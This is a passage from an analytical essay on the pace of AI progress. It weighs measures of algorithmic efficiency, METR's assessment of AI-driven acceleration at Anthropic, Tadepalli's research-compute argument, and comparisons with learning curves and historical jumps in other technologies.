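The essay traces the underlying methods to the 1990s or earlier. It also describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network to replace the Transformer in a BERT-like model. When they trained the new model on the same data, it performed about as well as the original. The essay takes this as a hint that a dataset limits how much any model can learn from it.

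One such result only weakly supports that conclusion, since two designs can perform equally well without either having reached a limit. Gundlach and colleagues also found that LSTMs fell far behind Transformers on the same text, so the choice of network can matter a lot. A more defensible version of the conclusion is that once developers have a good design, better data helps more than further changes to the design.

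The table's last row also uses "data" loosely. A program that checks answers contains no examples to learn from. The model produces many attempts and the program marks them, so most of the training material comes from running the model. That takes computing power and a method for learning from the marks, and whether to credit the program, the computing power or the method for the resulting progress is largely a matter of definition.

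Epoch AI thinks that data quality probably explains recent progress better than scale-dependent innovations do, because capabilities rose over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. But some studies found fast gains even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and Epoch AI is not convinced that either explanation fits the numbers.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

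Part of the disagreement comes from combining different things in one number. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the subject into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's judgment of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Network design, optimizers | A large gain from the Transformer, then probably less than 10-fold since 2018 |
| Handling long texts | Ways to reduce memory use | Probably very important, but hard to quantify |
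| Optimizations | Software fitted to particular chips | Perhaps 3- to 20-fold for a fixed setup, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Important, but hard to quantify |
| Changes that are not really about efficiency | Reasoning, handling images, using tools | Important, but not measurable as a saving in compute |

A tenfold gain since 2018 is about 30% a year, far below the estimates of threefold or more a year. Byrnes suspects that double counting explains part of the gap. In one of his examples, a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. When the company buys more chips, keeping them all busy becomes harder, and the rate falls to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software to bring the rate back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms, but an outsider who had already counted the new chips at 60% would count the same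 improvement twice by adding that gain.

Byrnes makes this point about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. That rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible for changes to the algorithms alone. Amodei may have meant only the current rate, although Byrnes doubts it. Byrnes also says he has no experience training language models.

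Byrnes checked his categories against Karpathy's report that the cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen roughly 600-fold. He suggests a plausible breakdown in which cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, optimizations 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. Without the hardware, the gain is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year, and better data is the largest factor. He did not measure the factors separately.

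His breakdown makes it look unlikely that the core learning method has improved very quickly. It is weaker evidence against the methods-and-data view as a whole, because reasoning falls in the last category and the change from GPT-4o to o3 was one of the largest improvements of the period.

### Whether industry money explains the methods too

The main reply to this view is that companies buy methods and data much as they buy chips. They pay researchers, hire experts to write examples and run thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it.

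Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has described how many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, so a company also needs a lot of compute to find out which ones work. If so, industry growth alone could still explain the pace of AI progress, even if larger training runs explain only a small part of the gains.

Three kinds of evidence would count against this reply. One would be if frontier efficiency began improving faster while spending on researchers, data and experiments grew no faster than before. Another would be if a company with a much smaller research budget repeatedly advanced the frontier as quickly as its richer rivals, without copying their models. The third would be if an idea that was inexpensive to develop produced a large gain at frontier scale, especially if companies had spent heavily for years without finding it.

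The timing of past speed-ups is a partial test of this view. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged, although the first of them came out five months later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that progress sped up only at OpenAI in 2024. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and nostalgebraist suggests that each company's progress accelerated when it began training reasoning models on a large scale.

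If so, the arrival of a particular method determined when each company sped up, which is hard to explain by a general rise in industry spending. But large-scale reinforcement learning is expensive, and Anthropic may have started later because it had less compute to spare. Another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that by late 2025 its coding agents had become good enough to help build their successors.

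## The view that AI is now speeding up its own development

People did the research behind most earlier technologies. AI would be different if coding agents can do some of the research needed to build their successors. A company could then get more research done without hiring anyone, and the amount would grow each time the model improved. Headcount and budgets would no longer be enough to explain the pace of progress.

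Machine tools and chips are partial precedents. A good lathe can cut parts for a more accurate lathe, and computers help engineers design better chips. But people decided what to build and judged whether it worked, so the supply of skilled people still limited progress.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI can take over much more of this work because most progress is incremental. Big ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The accumulated-engineering view describes progress in much the same way. The two views differ over who makes the small improvements, and therefore over whether the industry's money, chips and staff can explain the pace.

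### What Claude does in Anthropic's research

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

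Claude has improved fastest at tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

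The evidence about research judgment is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model in November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this does not show that Claude has better judgment than the company's researchers. Anthropic says that Claude is still well behind people at choosing goals.

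### How much faster researchers work

These examples do not show how much more research the company gets done. A better measure is the researcher speed-up, which is how many times faster everyone would have to work without AI to accomplish as much as they do with it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. A month earlier, staff had put the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 at about two, Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

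People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Staff may also be estimating how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, rather than how much AI speeds up their work overall. Someone who would need four times as long to do this week's tasks by hand might not have chosen those tasks without AI.

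In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the true speed-up from Mythos Preview was by a factor of about 1.55. Thomas Kwa of METR gets about 2.8 from the eightfold rise in code. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest economic model, research output is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code.

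The estimated speed-up changes little if code and other work are harder to substitute for each other. If other work were the bottleneck, researchers would shift their time from coding to that work. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast, which would free up a lot of time for other work. This would make the overall speed-up a factor of 2.75.

Other assumptions affect Kwa's estimate of the speed-up more. If AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code to do the same job. The 2025 experiment gives a rough central estimate of 1.83 times as many lines, which would lower the speed-up to about 2. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate of the speed-up.

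A company whose researchers work 2.5 times as fast does not improve its models 2.5 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Greenblatt suggests this formula:

software progress = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Software progress here is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves, and each quantity is given as a multiple of its earlier level. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to larger training runs. If researchers work four times as fast and research compute stays the same, software progress rises to 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times its old rate. Overall progress then rises to 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, which he gives as about 1.75 times the old rate. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to each estimate.

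| Estimate | Period or model | Researcher speed-up | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 | 1.3 times |
| Staff poll | Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 | 1.75 times |
| Greenblatt | Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.2 times |
| Kwa | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 times |

None of these is enough to double the overall pace, which by this formula takes about a 5.3-fold speed-up. According to Greenblatt, the figure is about 8-fold in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling would take about a 40-fold speed-up, roughly ten times what it was seeing. Greenblatt thinks a speed-up that large would far more than double the pace.

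### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed outside assessment of whether progress at Anthropic has sped up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

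METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

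The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the data. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4. This may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. It may instead be because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 could be too low. METR also notes that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the tests, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to real work.

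METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is substantially uncertain about this and thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life".

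A doubling does not by itself show that AI is the cause. The similar speed-up in ECI scores in April 2024, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models, came when AI could do much less research. METR's time horizon measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. If nostalgebraist is right about when Anthropic adopted reasoning models, they could also explain some of Anthropic's later speed-up. METR's 80% is therefore the most important number in the assessment for the self-acceleration view, but also the hardest to check.

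### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up are also missing. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

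Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the point that matters most. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the conclusion represents the judgment of most of the staff who worked on the assessment, which implies that some disagreed or were unsure.

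METR disclosed a few other limitations. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities research. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

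Anthropic's own statements point in the same direction as METR's estimate. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain of this. Its central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research, and the threshold applies only if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed a related early warning threshold.

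Anthropic's incentives are unclear. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid self-improvement could impress investors and make a slowdown seem more urgent. That is a reason to want the redacted data, but it does not show that METR's estimate is wrong.

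### Whether one large model explains the jump

Some of the apparent acceleration could come from a single unusually large model. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one such model adds a one-time jump of 8 points. The index would rise 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual pace, and then 15 points again the next year.

Mythos Preview fits this description fairly well. It came two months after Opus 4.6 but represented about six months' worth of progress on Anthropic's index. Todd considers four explanations for the jump: chance or catching up with rivals, an unusually large training run, general skills that help with many long tasks at once, and researchers working faster. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large, though a company can also charge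 more because customers will pay it.

The timing also makes faster researchers an unlikely explanation for this jump, because Anthropic built Mythos Preview with the help of earlier models. Even if staff were right that Opus 4.6 doubled their output, by Greenblatt's formula overall progress would be only 1.3 times as fast as before, and in those two months it was three times as fast.

A large training run could also make Anthropic's figures on code misleading. A more capable model writes more code and scores higher on benchmarks, so both measures would jump when the model arrived, even if the extra code had neither sped up research nor contributed to the higher scores.

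The explanation has become less convincing since the spring, because Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress took one step up with Mythos and then continued at its old rate, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Including the unreleased models and other recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

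METR's finding about training compute is also evidence against the idea that ever-larger models caused the faster pace. One unusually large model probably accounts for part of the jump in April 2026, but it does not explain why the faster pace continued into the autumn.

### From a doubled pace to ten times the research labor

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, Cotra argues, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two times. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all of the acceleration in effective compute. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from methods, and k the factor by which progress in methods speeds up. For overall progress to double,

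s × k + (1 − s) = 2

If methods supplied two-thirds of earlier progress, k is 2.5; it is 3 if they supplied half, and would be about 3.2 with the 45% share in Genewein and colleagues' calculation. Cotra's best estimate is 2.5 to 3, but she uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Cotra assumes that research labor and experiments matter equally, so progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of research compute. If research compute stays on its earlier trend, labor has to rise by the square of the required gain, so doubling progress in methods takes 4 times as much labor and tripling it takes 9 times as much.

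That range of four to nine applies to the start of the acceleration. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so each later improvement takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more computing power. The number of researchers is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more of the labor to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the labor gain would have to be about tenfold. Whether AI can increase its contribution quickly enough is a separate question.

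Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Ten times as many employees would achieve much less, because people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in order. She supports her estimate with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their current speed-up at about twelvefold. These reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier polls, so they only weakly confirm her estimate.

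If AI has doubled the pace of its own development while research compute has only kept to its earlier growth trend, researchers must be working roughly ten times as fast. Anyone who finds that speedup hard to believe has reason to doubt one of those two assumptions.

### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli questions the assumption about research compute. On November 28 he argued that a company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would want to run many more experiments. If researchers have twice as many ideas to test but no more chips, ideas have to wait, and each additional chip becomes more valuable to the company.

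He uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI multiplies research labor by K. If computing power costs the same however much the company buys, the formula implies that it should also multiply research compute by K. Software progress then rises by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

With K = 2.5, faster researchers multiply the pace of software progress by 2.5^0.55, or about 1.66, and extra experiments multiply it by 2.5^0.45, or about 1.51. Together they make software progress 2.5 times as fast, which doubles overall progress if software previously supplied two-thirds of it. On a logarithmic scale, faster researchers account for 55% of the gain and extra experiments for 45%.

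METR credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli splits that 80% in the same proportions, as Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, sets out:

- AI's direct effect on researchers: 0.55 × 80% = 44%
- Additional research compute: 0.45 × 80% = 36%
- Everything else: 20%

If Tadepalli is right, the required researcher speed-up is also much more plausible. Researchers would need to work about 2.5 times as fast, rather than five or ten times, provided research compute also rose 2.5-fold above its old path. That speed-up matches Kwa's central estimate for the spring. The calculation doesn't account for easier ideas being used up, so the true requirement by October would be somewhat higher.

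### Training compute and research compute

METR's statement that training compute did not cause the acceleration does not rule out Tadepalli's explanation, which concerns research compute. Effective compute rises in direct proportion to training compute, whereas research compute raises it only if the experiments lead to better methods.

A company could therefore run many more experiments while its training runs kept growing at the usual rate. Outsiders would see better methods arriving faster without any acceleration in training compute. Anyone who didn't distinguish compute for training from compute for experiments would conclude that chips played no part in the faster progress, and would credit AI with what the extra experiments had achieved.

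The same confusion can affect estimates of how much AI must speed up researchers. Kwa calculates that a speed-up of about 3.5 times would double research progress, while Greenblatt calculates that doubling AI progress would take a speed-up of 5.3 times. Both use the same exponents, but Greenblatt's figure is higher because it also accounts for the third of progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not directly speed up.

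METR's interviews give Tadepalli's case some support. According to Barlark, one researcher said that people were limited by "ideas & compute" and no longer by code. METR also expected no serious shortage of computing power for experiments in the coming year, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can simply add more.

There is no public figure for how fast Anthropic's research compute has grown. You's estimate of fourfold yearly growth covers all of the company's spending on computing power, including training and serving customers. Research compute was already growing before the acceleration and helping to maintain the old pace, so it can explain part of the speed-up only if it has grown faster than it used to. Tadepalli gives a good reason to expect this, but that is weaker evidence than a measured increase would be.

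### How far the split depends on the assumptions

The exponents in the formula are guesses. Greenblatt considers it somewhat plausible that the exponent on labor is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7, with compute making up the rest. The table shows what each value implies. In the middle column, research compute stays on its old path and software progress must become 2.5 times as fast. In the last column, research compute rises in step with labor, and Tadepalli's split is applied to METR's 80%.

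| Exponent on labor | Researcher speed-up needed to double overall progress | AI's direct share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 40% |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 44% |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 56% |

AI's direct share stays below half unless the exponent on labor is above about 0.63. An exponent of 0.9 would bring the share close to METR's figure. Barlark reports that Tadepalli considers a value that high unlikely, because Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If companies spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes, labor cannot be nine times as important as compute.

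The assumption that computing power has a constant price is weaker, as Tadepalli concedes. To add research compute, Anthropic has to buy more chips in a tight market or divert them from training and paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company will add less, and AI will account for more of the combined effect of AI and research compute. But for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of the amount.

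Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to research. For the same 80% share, it would have made less than a third of the ideal increase after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading AI company paid so little attention to how it used its chips. Such inattention seems unlikely at a company that spends so much on computing power, although long contracts and construction delays could still slow its response.

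### Growth or feedback

The additional chips can count as industry growth or as part of the feedback from AI, depending on the comparison. On Tadepalli's figures, if the pace doubled with AI's help, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without that help, because Anthropic would have had no reason to expand its experiments so much. If Anthropic had bought the same chips but AI had not helped its researchers directly, the pace would have been about 1.5 times the old one. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could therefore both be correct, since METR's figure can include spending that AI caused and Tadepalli's excludes it.

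Older industries had a similar loop. Better solar panels attracted buyers, whose money paid for research and larger factories. Studies of those industries usually count that spending as growth, even though the improving product helped cause it. A fair comparison between AI and solar power should therefore count the additional research compute as growth too.

Solar companies, however, expanded because customers bought more panels, whereas Anthropic would have a reason to run more experiments even if its sales had not changed, because each experiment now takes less of a researcher's time. Its demand for compute to run those experiments would weaken if AI stopped making researchers faster. It therefore makes sense for forecasters to treat the additional compute as part of the feedback. Tadepalli argues that his result favors regulatory limits on research compute, since faster researchers would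 achieve less without it.

On Tadepalli's figures, growth in money, chips and staff explains at most 56% of the acceleration. That share includes the effect of all the additional compute and everything METR did not attribute to AI. The other 44% would come from AI doing research work that the same number of people could not otherwise have done. If the true figure is 50% rather than METR's 80%, AI's direct share falls to about 28%, and industry growth could account for most, but not all, of the speed-up at Anthropic.

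## Whether AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did

If AI is an ordinary technology, it should improve at a rate that other industries have reached, at least after accounting for how quickly AI companies have grown. A much faster rate would need some other explanation. The rates are hard to compare because AI has no measure as simple as price per watt.

### Why AI progress has no natural unit

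Cost has a true zero, so ratios between costs are meaningful. A solar module at $1 per watt costs half as much as one at $2, whatever the currency. Ratios between scores on a capability index don't have this meaning, because the index's designers choose both its zero and the size of a point. The same is true of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Going from 10°C to 20°C looks like a doubling, but in Fahrenheit it is a rise from 50 to 68.

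Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each model scores 10 points higher on an index than the last. Each 10-point gain corresponds to a tenfold increase in effective compute and a rise of 1 in the log-odds of passing a test question.

| Year | Capability index | Effective compute | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 73% |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 88% |
| 3 | 130 | 1,000 | 95% |

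The same four models show linear progress on the index, exponential progress in effective compute and slowing progress on the test, where the yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 7. The growth rate of the index is also arbitrary, because it depends on where the scale's zero is set. If the index's designers had subtracted 90 from every score, the first year's progress would be a doubling from 10 to 20 instead of a 10% rise.

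Tadepalli (2026) builds a mathematical model of AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The level of technology in his equations "has no natural units", so he works with ratios between growth rates instead.

Time horizons are measured in hours, which do have a zero, but multiplying the length of a task by ten doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small improvement in a model could raise its time horizon from about 2 minutes to 30, which would look like a surge.

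METR describes the trend as exponential because an exponential curve fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and the data showed no sign of slowing (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The doubling time also seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So time horizons are useful for comparing AI with its own past, but not for determining whether AI is improving faster than solar panels did.

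### The falling price of a fixed result

Price allows a fairer comparison. One can track how the cost of a particular result, such as a watt of solar capacity or a given score on a test, changes over time.

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier et al., 2025) takes scores that leading AI models had reached on six tests and tracks the price of the cheapest model able to match each one. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls covered only the most recent year of data, so they may not last.

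A price that falls 50-fold a year halves about every 65 days. Solar module prices took almost seven years to halve, based on figures from Kavlak and colleagues. Lithium-ion battery cell prices took about five years, based on the 13% yearly decline that Ziegler and Trancik (2021) report in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*.

A small part of the fall in AI prices comes from cheaper hardware rather than better AI. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. Counted in doublings, that would explain about 10% of a 50-fold fall in prices, or 18% of a 9-fold fall.

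Pricing decisions can matter more over short periods. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the index in September 2026. Argon cost $1.99 per task with a 50% launch discount and would have cost $3.98 without it, while Astra cost $3.26. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower and cost about $0.74. A researcher who tracks the cheapest model at each score could therefore record a large price drop when a company starts a promotion or releases a smaller model.

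The unit of price also matters, because Cottier and colleagues used prices per token, but models differ in how many tokens they need for a task. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Argon wrote 62,000 tokens per task and Astra wrote 27,000. Argon's cost per token written was just over a quarter of Astra's, but its cost per finished task was only 39% lower.

Distillation also lowers prices, because the price of a small model does not have to cover the cost of developing the large model it learned from. It is hard to estimate how much of the fall in prices is due to distillation, because companies rarely disclose how they trained their small models.

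*The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, tries to separate some of these causes. It finds that the price of achieving a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The researchers then looked only at open models, because many companies can host them and competition should keep their prices close to costs. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute a gain of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, though this figure still includes distillation.

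| What a dollar buys | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Solar module capacity | 1980–2012 | 1.11-fold |
| Battery cell capacity | 1992–2016 | 1.15-fold |
| AI chip performance | Since 2023 | 1.49-fold |
| A fixed AI test score, after removing hardware and competition | Up to 2025 | 3-fold |
| A fixed AI test score, Gundlach's full estimate | Up to 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| A fixed AI test score, Cottier's estimate | Up to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |

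AI is improving faster than the other technologies even on the lowest of its three estimates. However, the solar and battery figures are averages over decades, whereas the AI figures cover a few years, often starting when a capability was new and expensive. New technologies often improve rapidly at first. By Korzekwa's figures, light intensity rose faster than the lowest AI rate for over 15 years after the laser was invented, though this measures performance, not price.

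In *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2021) divided almost all US patents into 1,757 technology domains and predicted each domain's yearly rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the citation network. The predicted rates range from about 2% a year, for mechanical hair removal and similar skin treatments, to more than 200% a year. About 80% of domains have rates below 25%, and most of the fastest involve software.

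A threefold gain is a rise of 200%, so by this comparison AI's algorithms improve about as fast as the fastest software technologies. A 50-fold gain would be far above the range. The comparison is rough because Singh and colleagues predicted most of their rates rather than measuring them, and patents are a poor record of methods that AI companies publish or keep secret.

### Allowing for the industry's growth

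A learning curve would predict unusually fast improvement in an industry that grows as quickly as AI. Whether it would predict improvement as fast as AI's depends on what counts as output.

Output doubles about 1.3 times a year if it is measured by the computing power of AI chips sold. At that rate, a 3-fold yearly fall in price works out to a 56% cut per doubling, and a 9-fold fall to an 81% cut. Both are much steeper than the 20% Wright found for airplanes.

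The other option is to count what customers receive. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about 4.6-fold during 2025. If the price of a given capability fell 9-fold over the same period, the companies would have sold about 41 times as much, measured at constant capability. Output would then have doubled 5.4 times while the price halved 3.2 times, which is a price cut of 34% per doubling of output. If the price fell 50-fold instead, the cut would be 39% per doubling.

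By this measure, AI's improvement is still fairly steep, but it no longer looks different in kind from that of airplanes or solar panels. The calculation is partly circular, though, because a faster fall in price automatically produces a larger estimate of output. Most customers also buy newer models instead of more of the old capability. I would give more weight to the chip figure, which avoids the circularity, and conclude that AI prices have fallen faster than the industry's growth would lead us to expect. But the extra decline could come from companies copying one another's models or cutting their margins, neither of which improves the best models.

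### Sudden jumps in past technologies

A technology can also improve abruptly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes AI Impacts' search for such jumps in 37 trends, such as the length of bridges, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. For each record-breaking event, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the jump equaled. They called a jump moderate if it equaled 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it equaled more than 100.

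Ten events produced large jumps from a clear earlier trend, and another five produced moderate ones. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge. Another 48 events departed from their trends by at least ten years' worth of progress, but those trends were too unclear for the departures to mean much.

These counts don't measure how often technologies jump. As Korzekwa explains, people suggested many of the cases because they already looked like jumps, and the researchers favored those with a clear measure of progress. Closer study often made a jump look smaller, because less famous inventions had already sped up the trend. For example, argon flashes and electrical discharge lamps preceded the laser.

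No AI advance with a well-measured history seems to have brought more than ten years of progress at once, measured at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no jump that large in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet's 2012 victory in image recognition was also a smaller jump, judged against the contest's two previous years.

More recent advances don't come close either. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o, which is less than four years of progress at 6 points a year, the pace for models that don't reason as o3 does. Brunborg's entry in the NanoGPT speedrun equaled a little under two years of progress at the pace of earlier records. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) saw progress on software tasks that was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but no very large jumps, despite several training runs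 much bigger than GPT-4's.

The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is another possible sign of faster progress. A LessWrong commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests, without claiming to know, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years' worth of research at once. If so, most of the improvement was delayed progress.

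The mathematical proofs of 2026 would probably count as an unclear case under the study's rules. AI had settled almost no famous open problems before then, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with.

The definition also makes it harder for a fast-moving field to qualify. Conventional explosives improved by only 20% in the century before 1945, so a new explosive 25% better than the last would have counted as a large jump. At 14 points a year on the ECI, an AI model would have to gain 1,400 points to represent a century of progress. The fact that no model has done so doesn't show that AI is improving slowly.

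A lasting change in the rate of progress may be a better comparison. Korzekwa reports that telecommunications performance, measured as bandwidth times distance, doubled every six years before fiber optics and every two years afterward. The speed of Atlantic crossings doubled in about 300 years under sail and about 50 with steam, then doubled twice in less than 40 years with aircraft. For AI, the ECI's growth rose from 6 points a year to 14, and METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled.

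Those accelerations are smaller than a threefold or sixfold one, although the units differ and Korzekwa picked striking examples. A new method can therefore double the pace of progress, so other evidence is needed to show that AI's own research caused a doubling.

Some of the large jumps also had more to do with money than invention. Korzekwa thinks many records for ship size and building height were set mainly because someone had the means and desire to build something large. An AI company might produce a similar jump by paying for an enormous training run, without any new method.

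### Ramez Naam's comparison with real work

All these comparisons assume that test scores reflect how useful AI is. Ramez Naam, an author and clean-energy investor who was early to forecast cheap solar power, thinks the most influential tests greatly exaggerate its usefulness. He had already argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) against expecting runaway self-improvement.

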